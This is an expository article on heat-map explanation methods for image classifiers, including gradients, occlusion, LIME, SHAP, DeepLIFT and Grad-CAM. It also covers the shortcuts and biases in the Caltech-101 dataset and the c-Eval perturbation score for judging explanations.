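# Explanation methods for image classifiers on Caltech-101, and what benchmark tests of explanations can show

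## What a heat-map explanation claims and how the main methods compute one

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one score for each category it has learned. An explanation method takes the classifier, a picture and one of the categories, and marks the parts of the picture that mattered for that category's score. The output is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which holds one importance value per pixel or region and appears as a colour overlay on the picture.

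People who build or use classifiers use heat maps to find out whether a network has learned the object itself or something that happens to lie near it. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation in computer vision, lists glaucoma diagnosis and chest X-rays among the applications. Heat maps are only useful for this if they represent the network accurately, so researchers have tried to score explanation methods on public image collections. One such collection, Caltech-101, dates from 2003 and holds 9,146 photographs in 101 object categories, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects that testers can compare with heat maps. It is harder to tell whether a good match is evidence about the network, because that depends on what a heat map means.

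### From pixels to a score

The classifiers here are mostly convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the standard design in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A colour image passes through a series of layers, each of which slides small learned filters across the previous layer's output, and the network outputs a vector of class probabilities. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write this as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where $f$ extracts features from the image $x$ and $g$, the classifier head, turns them into a prediction.

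Just before the probabilities the network holds one unnormalised number per class, the logit. With $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the last step (the softmax) is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

A heat map of a class's logit can differ from a heat map of its probability. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If painting over a patch lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the cat logit unchanged, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88. A heat map of the cat probability would count the patch as evidence against "cat", while a heat map of the cat logit would give it a value of zero. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason when they generated images that maximise a class score, and they used the same score for their heat maps. Zeiler and Fergus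 recorded the probability instead.

### The plain gradient

If the class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, nobody would need an explanation method, because the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. Simonyan and colleagues start from that case and carry it over to deep networks with a local approximation. Close to a given image $I_0$, the first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score:

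$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Back-propagation, the procedure used to calculate derivatives during training, computes all of these weights in a single backward pass. Each pixel has three colour channels, so it has three derivatives, and the heat map uses the largest absolute value among them: $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ij,k}|$.

Such a map shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, so a tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues add that such pixels can be expected to correspond to the object's location. This may well be true of a good classifier, but it does not follow from the derivation.

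A worse problem is that the derivative can be zero for an input that contributes to the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a network of two inputs. Its output is $y = \min(1, i_1 + i_2)$, so the score rises until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If $i_1$ and $i_2$ represent the two headlights in a photograph of a car, either one is enough for a full score. When both are present ($i_1 = i_2 = 1$), a small change to one of them doesn't change the output. Both derivatives are therefore zero and both headlights are dark on the map, even though the whole score comes from them.

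### Occlusion

A tiny change is only one kind of change. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier again, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated. Written as an importance value, the patch at position $p$ gets the drop it causes,

$$R_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered}),$$

where $f_c$ is whichever class score the user has picked. In one of their photographs a pomeranian has a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another, of a car, the strongest late-layer feature responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of a picture that excites some unit inside the network most strongly need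 not be the part on which the answer depends. (The same paper reports results on Caltech-101, with only the network's final layer retrained, so the dataset and this style of explanation have been together from early on.)

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the classifier, and the number it gives is easy to understand. But it is slow, because four hundred positions of the square require four hundred runs of the network, while the gradient needs only one backward pass. The user also has to decide what to put where the patch was, and even a plain grey square adds something new to the picture. Occlusion also fails on the headlights example. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, when either headlight is covered, the other keeps the score at 1, so each gets a drop of zero.

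### LIME

The obvious remedy is to hide several regions at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do this in LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The procedure begins by cutting the image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar pixels, and from then on treats each superpixel as a single feature that is either present (1) or greyed out (0). A mask $z'$ is a list of such ones and zeros. LIME draws masks at random, builds the corresponding partly grey images $z$, and collects the classifier's score $f(z)$ for each. Then it fits a linear function $g(z')$ to those scores, by minimising

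$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered image and the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks. A superpixel's importance is its coefficient in the fitted function. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues let only a fixed number $K$ of superpixels have a non-zero coefficient. With $K = 10$, they explained a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues took as a sensible reason for the network's mistake.

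*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 random masks. Fifty superpixels allow $2^{50}$ masks, more than $10^{15}$, so LIME fits its explanation to a tiny fraction of them. By default, LIME draws the superpixels with Quick-Shift, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this segmentation crucial because LIME can only assign importance to whole regions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this representation cannot explain some predictions. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of present and absent superpixels will explain the label, because the sepia covers the whole image.

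The headlight example has only four masks, so the fit is easy to do by hand. If each removal halves a mask's weight and we leave out the limit on $K$, LIME gives each headlight 1/3, which is better than zero. This value depends on $\sigma$, falling towards 0 when the weighting is very narrow and rising towards 1/2 when it is very wide. The fitted line is also slightly off for the untouched image, where it ought to be most accurate. With the halving weights, it predicts a score of 1.11, while the true score is 1.

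### SHAP and the Shapley value

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME's weights are heuristic and that, with those weights, the importance values need not add up to the score they are supposed to explain. Their replacement, SHAP, is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

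Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds to the score when it is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds to the score over every order in which the features could be added. For the headlights there are two orders. In each, the first headlight raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each headlight gets 1/2.

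Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that are sums of per-feature amounts, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The amounts add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its amount does not go down (consistency).

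That is a strong theorem, but it assumes $v$ has already been chosen, which is the hard part for images because a network cannot run on a photograph with parts missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. They then simplify by treating features as independent of each other and, in the version that needs the least computation, fill the gaps with average values. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, that filling the gaps from a reference distribution and conditioning on what is visible give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. Accounts of LIME also differ on how it fills the gaps. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out a missing superpixel, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as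 replacing it with an average of neighbouring pixels.

The sum also has a term for every subset, which for 50 superpixels is hopeless. Kernel SHAP gets round this by going back to LIME's regression with different weights. For $M$ features and a mask that keeps $|z'|$ of them, the weight is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

The fit gives the most weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. The full and empty masks have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the classifier's output on both, which makes its coefficients add up to the difference between those two outputs. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit uses every mask, and estimates of them if it uses a sample.

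### DeepLIFT

A network has internal structure that LIME and Kernel SHAP ignore. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, uses it to get an answer in a single backward pass, like the gradient, but for a large change instead of a tiny one. The user picks a reference input that stands for "nothing there". DeepLIFT runs the network on the real image and on the reference, and compares every unit's activity in the two runs. Write $\Delta t$ for the difference in the output and $\Delta x_i$ for the difference in input $i$. The contributions $C$ have to satisfy

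$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

To find contributions, DeepLIFT defines a multiplier, the contribution divided by the input difference, $m = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$. Multipliers pass backwards from layer to layer much as derivatives do. At a nonlinear unit, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the overall change in output divided by the overall change in input, whereas the gradient would use the slope at one point.

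The headlight network shows the difference. It computes $h = \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and returns $y = 1 - h$. The reference is darkness, $i_1 = i_2 = 0$, and the real image has $i_1 = i_2 = 1$. Between the two, $1 - i_1 - i_2$ falls from 1 to −1 while $h$ falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$. Each headlight changes the inner quantity by −1, and therefore contributes −1/2 to the change in $h$ and +1/2 to the change in $y$. The plain method found nothing because the gradient of $h$ is zero at the real image.

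The drawback is that the method needs a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice critical and suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background they use an all-black image, which is reasonable, but a photograph of a car park has no such neutral state. With a black reference, a black pixel has $\Delta x = 0$, so its contribution is zero however the pixel affects the network's output. Deep SHAP, a variant from Lundberg and Lee, uses average values as the reference and treats the result as a quick approximation to Shapley values.

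DeepLIFT gives another reason to explain logits. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 1, turns it into a probability. The reference value for both inputs is zero. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole gain of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the gain is still about 0.5 but is split equally, so the importance of $x_1$ halves to 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

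### Grad-CAM

The methods so far assign importance to pixels or superpixels. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of small grids called channels, each of which shows where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because it captures fairly abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and retains some information about position.

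Let $A^k$ be the grid of channel $k$, with $Z$ cells, and let $y^c$ be the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM first computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell, and averages these over the grid to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Then it adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

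$$L^c = \max\!\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Here is the whole computation for two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Let the activities be

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the derivatives of the class logit be

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

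The averages are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.3$. The weighted sum, and the map after the cut, are

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.3\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Stretched over the photograph, this map is bright at the top left and faint at the bottom left. The top right cell counted against the class (−0.9), but on the finished map it looks the same as the bottom right cell, which had no activity. Averaging also discards how the derivative varies between cells. At the top left, channel 1 had a derivative of 0.8, but Grad-CAM multiplied its activity by 0.5, the mean derivative across the grid.

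The grid in the original paper's networks is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16-by-16 block of pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their map for the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog was very similar to an occlusion map and took a small fraction of the computation. They set negative values to zero because those values probably belong to other categories in the image, and because without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and were worse at locating the object. The second reason means that agreement with the object's position helped justify the design before anyone used it to grade the result.

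### The same network, different maps

In the headlight network, either feature is enough. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a network that needs both, $o = \min(i_1, i_2)$. The table below shows how the methods divide the credit when zero is both the reference and the replacement value, and LIME's weights halve with each removal. It omits Grad-CAM because these networks have no convolutional channels.

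| Method | Either suffices: min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1) | Both needed: min(i₁, i₂) at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| SHAP | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

The output is 1 in both columns, and all the rows are correct, but they use different definitions of importance. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the last entry as misleading and offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits the credit evenly. For real networks, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report its choices, including the reference and replacement, together with the map.

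Despite this, the methods are still in use. Nguyen and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the standard that later work tries to refine, and the plain gradient as the noisy method from which the family developed. They also note that vision transformers, a newer kind of network, have no spatial convolutional layers, so researchers explain them with methods that use the network's attention weights instead. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026) studies LIME, applying its sequence of segmentation, masking and weighted regression to scanned pages. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey includes SHAP, DeepLIFT and occlusion in the families it compares.

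### Faithful and plausible

If the maps disagree, some of them presumably describe the network better than others. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A heat map's faithfulness depends on whether the bright regions are the ones that affect the model's output, and by how much.

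Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that shows how a plausible heat map can differ from a faithful one. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 hand-picked photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow had become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset without being part of the object. If this classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", a heat map highlighting the muzzle and ears would look plausible but misrepresent what the classifier used. A faithful heat map would highlight the ground under the dog, but a viewer who doesn't know how the classifier was trained may well think the explanation method is broken. For a classifier that does use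 the animal, a faithful method would also highlight the muzzle and ears, and nobody could distinguish it by eye from a procedure that just finds dogs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation approximates the model and has to lose information, so a determined search will always find some input where the two disagree. The SHAP row of the table gives a small example: a network that needs only one of two features and a network that needs both receive the same pair of numbers. A heat map cannot show that either feature alone would be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the underlying assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, without endorsing it. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful a method is, for a particular model or task or for a particular region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders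 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their two definitions and the graded view.

### No answer key

A heat map can't be graded against the correct one, because nobody has the correct map for a trained network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Human annotation therefore can't supply the correct map. The outlines in Caltech-101 show where the object is, but not what the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human labels in any test of faithfulness. They add that wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and for a wrong prediction a human label shows only what the model should have done.

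So every test substitutes something else for the correct map, and Nguyen and colleagues find that none of these substitutes is an absolute standard. A dataset audit identifies the cues, inside and outside the object, that a classifier could have learned. Perturbation tests alter the regions that a heat map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Localisation measures score the overlap between the heat map and the annotated object. Some researchers scramble the network's learned weights and check that the heat map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. User studies measure whether seeing the explanations helps people judge the model or predict its behaviour. Other researchers build the model or the data themselves, so they know in advance which features the answer depends on. Mathematicians prove which properties a method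 has, or which combinations of properties no method can have.

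## What Caltech-101 contains and what a classifier can learn from it

A classifier can only learn cues that are in its training pictures, so it matters how people chose and prepared the pictures in Caltech-101. Fei-Fei Li, Marco Andreetto and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato collected them at the California Institute of Technology in September 2003, using Google searches and cleaning the results by hand. *Caltech 101* (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022), the dataset's catalogue entry, gives the image size as roughly 300 by 200 pixels and the number of images per category as about 40 to 800, with about 50 in most.

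The 101 categories include faces, watches, pianos and ants. A 102nd class holds assorted background clutter, and the usual total of 9,146 images includes it. (The copies in circulation seem to be two short. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes 9,144.)

The dataset has no official division into training and test images. In the 2000s researchers mostly trained on 15 or 30 images per category and tested on the rest. In *Beyond Bags of Features*, a 2006 paper on recognising scenes and objects, Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce trained on 30 images per category and tested on up to 50. The smallest category has 31 images by their count, which leaves one for testing. TensorFlow's ready-made split has 3,060 training images (30 for each of the 102 classes) and 6,084 test images. Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, instead uses 80% of the images for training. A category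 of 800 then supplies 640 training images and a category of 31 about 25, so accuracies from this split aren't comparable with those from a fixed number of training images per category.

The uneven category sizes also distort averages over images. Suppose a classifier gets all 770 test images of a large category right and the only test image of a small category wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9% averaged over images but 50% averaged over the two categories. Lazebnik and colleagues averaged over categories because some of the easiest categories are also among the largest. When explanation scores are averaged over images, one category of 800 images likewise counts as much as twenty categories of 40.

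Ultralytics still describes Caltech-101 as widely used to benchmark image classification. Its most useful feature for testing explanations is the hand-drawn outlines, but some copies don't include them. TensorFlow's version, for example, has only the category labels.

### Objects in the same place

By 2006 Caltech-101 had become the standard test for programs that recognise many categories. Ponce, Berg and colleagues reported in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* that accuracy had risen from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but they doubted that the rise alone showed better models of objects. Most of the photographs show one object in a stereotyped pose, roughly centred and filling most of the frame, with little clutter and little or nothing in front of it.

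Antonio Torralba, one of the group, showed this by averaging the pictures in each of 100 categories. He resized every picture to 150 by 128 pixels and took the mean colour at each position. People can still easily recognise many of the categories from these averages. If the objects had varied widely in place and pose, each average would have been a nearly uniform colour. Similar averages from the 2006 edition of PASCAL, a benchmark with more varied scenes, are much more uniform, and the categories are barely visible.

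An experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues shows how much a classifier can gain from this sameness. Their classifier used only counts of edge points, sorted into 16 types by direction and scale. With one count per type for the whole picture, its accuracy was 15.5%. When they also counted the edge points in each cell of finer and finer grids, up to 8 by 8 cells, accuracy rose to 54.0%, about level with the best published results. The only new information was where in the frame the edge points fell.

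Some of that gain is a legitimate use of shape, since the layout of edges amounts to a rough sketch of the object. But the sketch is only this useful because the object hardly moves from picture to picture. On the Graz dataset, where bicycles and people appear at many sizes and in many poses, adding the grids to a richer set of features raised the score for bicycles from 82.4 to 86.3. With those same features, Caltech-101 accuracy went from 41.2% to 64.6%. (The comparison is loose, because the Graz test only asks whether an object is present and leaves less room to improve.)

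### Shortcuts

One of the classifier's best categories was "minaret", at 97.6%. The dataset's makers had rotated some of the pictures, and rotating a photograph within a rectangular frame leaves empty corners that the software has to fill. Lazebnik and colleagues say these corner artefacts are irrelevant to the picture's meaning but stable enough to produce misleadingly high recognition rates.

The corners are a shortcut, like the snow under the wolves in the previous section. Training doesn't discourage such shortcuts, because it only rewards correct labels, and an ordinary test doesn't reveal them. Suppose 50 pictures in a collection have filled corners and 45 of them show minarets. The rule "filled corners, so minaret" is right nine times out of ten on the training images, and about as often on test images drawn at random from the same collection. The rule is useless on a tourist's photographs.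 To expose it, a tester needs pictures of minarets without filled corners, or pictures of other things with them.

Backgrounds are a more familiar shortcut. Ponce and colleagues summarise an experiment in which J. Zhang and colleagues used the annotations of the 2005 PASCAL images to separate features inside the object from features outside it. On a test set drawn from older sources such as the Caltech collections, the outside features alone were often enough to identify the category. On a second set of newly gathered photographs, they were less informative, and for bicycles they did little better than chance.

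A classifier trained and tested on both object and background features did no better than one that had only the object features, so it didn't need the background. But when the researchers trained on the original backgrounds and then shuffled backgrounds between the test pictures, accuracy fell sharply. A classifier can evidently be sensitive to a background that doesn't improve its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment on Caltech-101. But Ponce and colleagues list Caltech-101, "to some extent", among the datasets whose simple backgrounds make a high score weak evidence that a classifier will work well on real images.

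### A simple model with a high score

In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a model that should have failed, because nothing in it is designed to handle changes in an object's position, orientation or size. The model roughly imitates area V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, where many cells respond to edges of a particular direction and width. It converts a picture to grey, resizes the longer side to 150 pixels and applies 96 fixed filters (16 directions times six spatial frequencies). It then evens out the responses, compresses them and passes them to a linear classifier.

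The simple model classified 61% of images correctly with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. Guessing gets less than 1%, and a linear classifier on raw grey pixels got about 16% and 17%. The five leading programs in the comparison did no better than the simple model.

Either Pinto and colleagues had stumbled on a good model of vision or the test was too easy. To find out which, they made a two-category test by rendering images from three-dimensional models of cars and planes, and varied the position, size and pose of the objects by controlled amounts. As the variation increased, the model's accuracy dropped quickly and eventually reached 50%, which is chance for two categories. At one level of variation, raising the number of training images per category from 100 to 1,530 improved accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. They concluded that the model had done well on Caltech-101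 because the test was inadequate. They also noted that the backgrounds of Caltech-101 images vary strongly with the category, and that photographers had composed most of the shots.

LeCun, Lowe and four colleagues, including Pietro Perona, who had helped compile the dataset, replied in *Object Recognition, Computer Vision, and the Caltech 101*. They say the dataset intentionally lacks variation in position, scale and pose. It was meant for a system that could already handle such variation, so that the test could focus on what they considered the harder problem, the variety of shapes and textures within a category. They add that most of the programs Pinto and colleagues had beaten address some of this variation, and that researchers had tested them on other datasets too. They concede that the correlation between objects and backgrounds is a concern, and that the simple model's success suggests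 the baseline for a good score should be higher.

This is a fair defence of the dataset as a test of one skill, but it is less useful for interpreting heat maps. A network trained on these pictures can exploit the fixed poses and matching backgrounds whether or not the designers meant to leave them in, and its accuracy will not show that it has done so.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

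If classifiers learn cues peculiar to one collection, they should do worse on another. Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a standard classifier on each of six datasets to find pictures containing cars, and tested each trained classifier on all six. They then did the same for pictures containing people. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is 100 when every picture with the object ranks above every picture without it. Each test had 50 pictures with the object and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5. The table gives the results for three of the training sets.

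| Training set | Cars: same dataset | Cars: mean of the other five | People: same dataset | People: mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 |

The Caltech-101 classifiers are nearly perfect when tested on Caltech-101 but lose about three-quarters of their score on other datasets. Torralba and Efros found "virtually no observed generalization" and wrote that the field should have retired the dataset long ago. That is slightly too harsh, since the car classifier scored 26.7 on other datasets, well above the 5 expected from a random ranking, and must have learned something about cars that applies beyond Caltech-101. But the PASCAL classifier did better on cars from other datasets, even though it scored only 35.2 on its own.

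A drop like this doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut. Torralba and Efros point out that if a dataset defines "car" as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. A classifier could rely only on the object and still fail to transfer because it was trained on views from one angle. The Caltech-101 cars do have this problem. A classifier given car images cropped from five datasets identified the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, and the most typical Caltech cars were side views. So transfer results show that something in the training pictures was peculiar to the collection, but not whether it was the backgrounds, the camera angles or something else.

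### Patches too small to recognise

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, narrowed the possibilities by cropping every image in nine datasets to a 20-by-20-pixel square at its centre, which is about 0.7% of the area of a Caltech-101 photograph. The patches look like smudges of colour or texture. Model and Shamir argue that nobody could identify the object from them, but they rely on inspecting examples and did not test viewers.

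They then trained a classifier on the patches alone. Their software, Wndchrm, computes 2,885 numbers from each patch and mathematical transforms of it, describing properties such as textures, edges, shapes and brightness statistics. It ranks these numbers by how well they separate the categories in the training data and discards the least informative 85%. It then assigns each new patch to the category of the most similar training patches, giving more weight to the more informative numbers. For Caltech-101, they used 26 training and 4 test images per category and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

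Accuracy on Caltech-101 was 4.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. The classifier got about 18 of the 404 test patches right in each run, where guessing would get about 4. With patches from random positions, accuracy was 4.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet was a similar multiple of chance (0.69% against 0.15%), while PASCAL was closest to chance (7.6% against 5.3%). Accuracy was furthest above chance on datasets photographed under controlled conditions. On COIL-100, which shows 100 objects with the background removed, it was 70.6% against 1%.

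A small patch might still contain information about the object. Fur doesn't look like car paint, and a program may well detect the difference in 400 pixels when a person can't. Model and Shamir tested this by training a classifier to tell cars from animals using patches from one dataset, then testing it on patches from another. If it had learned to tell fur from paint, it should also work on the second dataset. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 was right 72.6% of the time within Caltech-101, but only 50.4% to 51.8% of the time on the other three datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on the other datasets scored 48.9% to 51.4% on Caltech-101. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 to tell cars from people scored about 71% within that dataset and about 52% on PASCAL.

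The cues that separate the Caltech-101 patches therefore seem specific to that dataset. Model and Shamir suggest that images of one category may share something from the way people took or chose them, such as the lighting, the photographer or the taste of the person who picked pictures from the web. Another possibility is that the datasets differ in resolution, so a 20-pixel patch covers a different amount of fur in each and even a real texture cue might not transfer.

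This experiment shows that tiny patches of Caltech-101 pictures carry cues to the category that people cannot recognise. It does not show that classifiers read the background. The main patches came from the centre, where the object usually is, so many of them must show part of the object, and the random patches mix object and background. Model and Shamir did isolate the background in another dataset, NEC Animals, by cutting patches from the bottom right corner, where there was only a standard backdrop. Accuracy on those patches was 33.7%, against 1.7% by chance. The cues in the Caltech-101 patches are weak, since they gave an accuracy of only 4.5%. Programs of 2006 reached 60% or more on whole pictures, so most of their success must have come from something larger than a patch.

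### Consequences for heat maps

All these audits describe cues available in the pictures, but they do not show whether a particular network uses them. A heat map is supposed to help determine that.

If a network trained on Caltech-101 recognises minarets partly by the filled corners, its heat maps pose the same problem as those of the wolf classifier. A faithful heat map would be bright in the corners, outside the hand-drawn outline, so a localisation measure would score it lower than a map that highlighted only the tower.

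Model and Shamir point out that if a seemingly blank background patch can reveal the category, the object's pixels probably contain similar traces, so removing the background does not guarantee a test free of them. A network could then rely on the lighting of a particular batch of photographs and detect it in the flamingo's own feathers. The heat map would be bright on the flamingo and would correctly show which pixels the network used, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised a bird. Comparing the heat map with the object's outline cannot reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut lies inside the outline.

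Centred objects cause a different problem: any map that is brighter in the middle will tend to look good, even one made without using the network. The problem comes from the test pictures, so it applies however the network was trained.

Whether a network learns the shortcuts, however, depends on its training. A network trained on other photographs and only tested on Caltech-101 had no opportunity to learn that filled corners mean "minaret". It can still do reasonably well on Caltech-101. In Torralba and Efros's experiment, the classifier trained to find people on ImageNet scored 76.7 on Caltech-101, far above its 20.7 on ImageNet. It may have learned other shortcuts from ImageNet, which the Caltech-101 audits don't cover.

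Many networks are only partly trained on Caltech-101, like the one whose last layer Zeiler and Fergus retrained on it. The earlier layers contain nothing specific to this dataset, but the last layer learns which of their features go with which label. If one of those features responds to a filled corner, the last layer can associate it with "minaret". Two studies can therefore apply the same explanation method to the same Caltech-101 photographs but explain networks that learned quite different cues.

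## Explanation methods compared on Caltech-101

A faithful heat map can disagree with the outline of the object, so a score that ignores the outline would be useful. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) proposed one, c-Eval, in *Evaluating Explainers via Perturbation*. It is based on the idea that if parts of a picture are important to a prediction, the prediction should be hard to change while those parts stay the same. They used c-Eval to compare LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on Caltech-101, and published a revised paper, *c-Eval*, in 2021.

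### How the score works

For c-Eval, an explanation is a set $e$ of features, such as the pixels or superpixels with the highest importance values. The tester holds these fixed, alters the rest of the picture $x$, and looks for the smallest alteration $\delta$ that changes the classifier's label:

$$c(e) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{with } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \in e \text{ and } \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) \neq \mathrm{label}(x).$$

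The L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Vu and colleagues chose it partly because efficient algorithms for minimising it already existed, and they note that nobody has established which distance measure suits explanations best.

Raw values of $c(e)$ aren't comparable between pictures, because some pictures need a much smaller change than others to flip the label. Most comparisons therefore use the ratio $C(e) = c(e)/c(\emptyset)$, where $c(\emptyset)$ is the smallest change that flips the label with nothing held fixed. A ratio of 1 means that holding the explanation fixed made the label no harder to change.

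The explanations also have to be the same size. Fixing more features leaves fewer ways to change the label, so $c(e)$ stays level or rises as the explanation grows. Without a size limit, a method could win by marking the whole picture, because nothing could then change and the score would be infinite.

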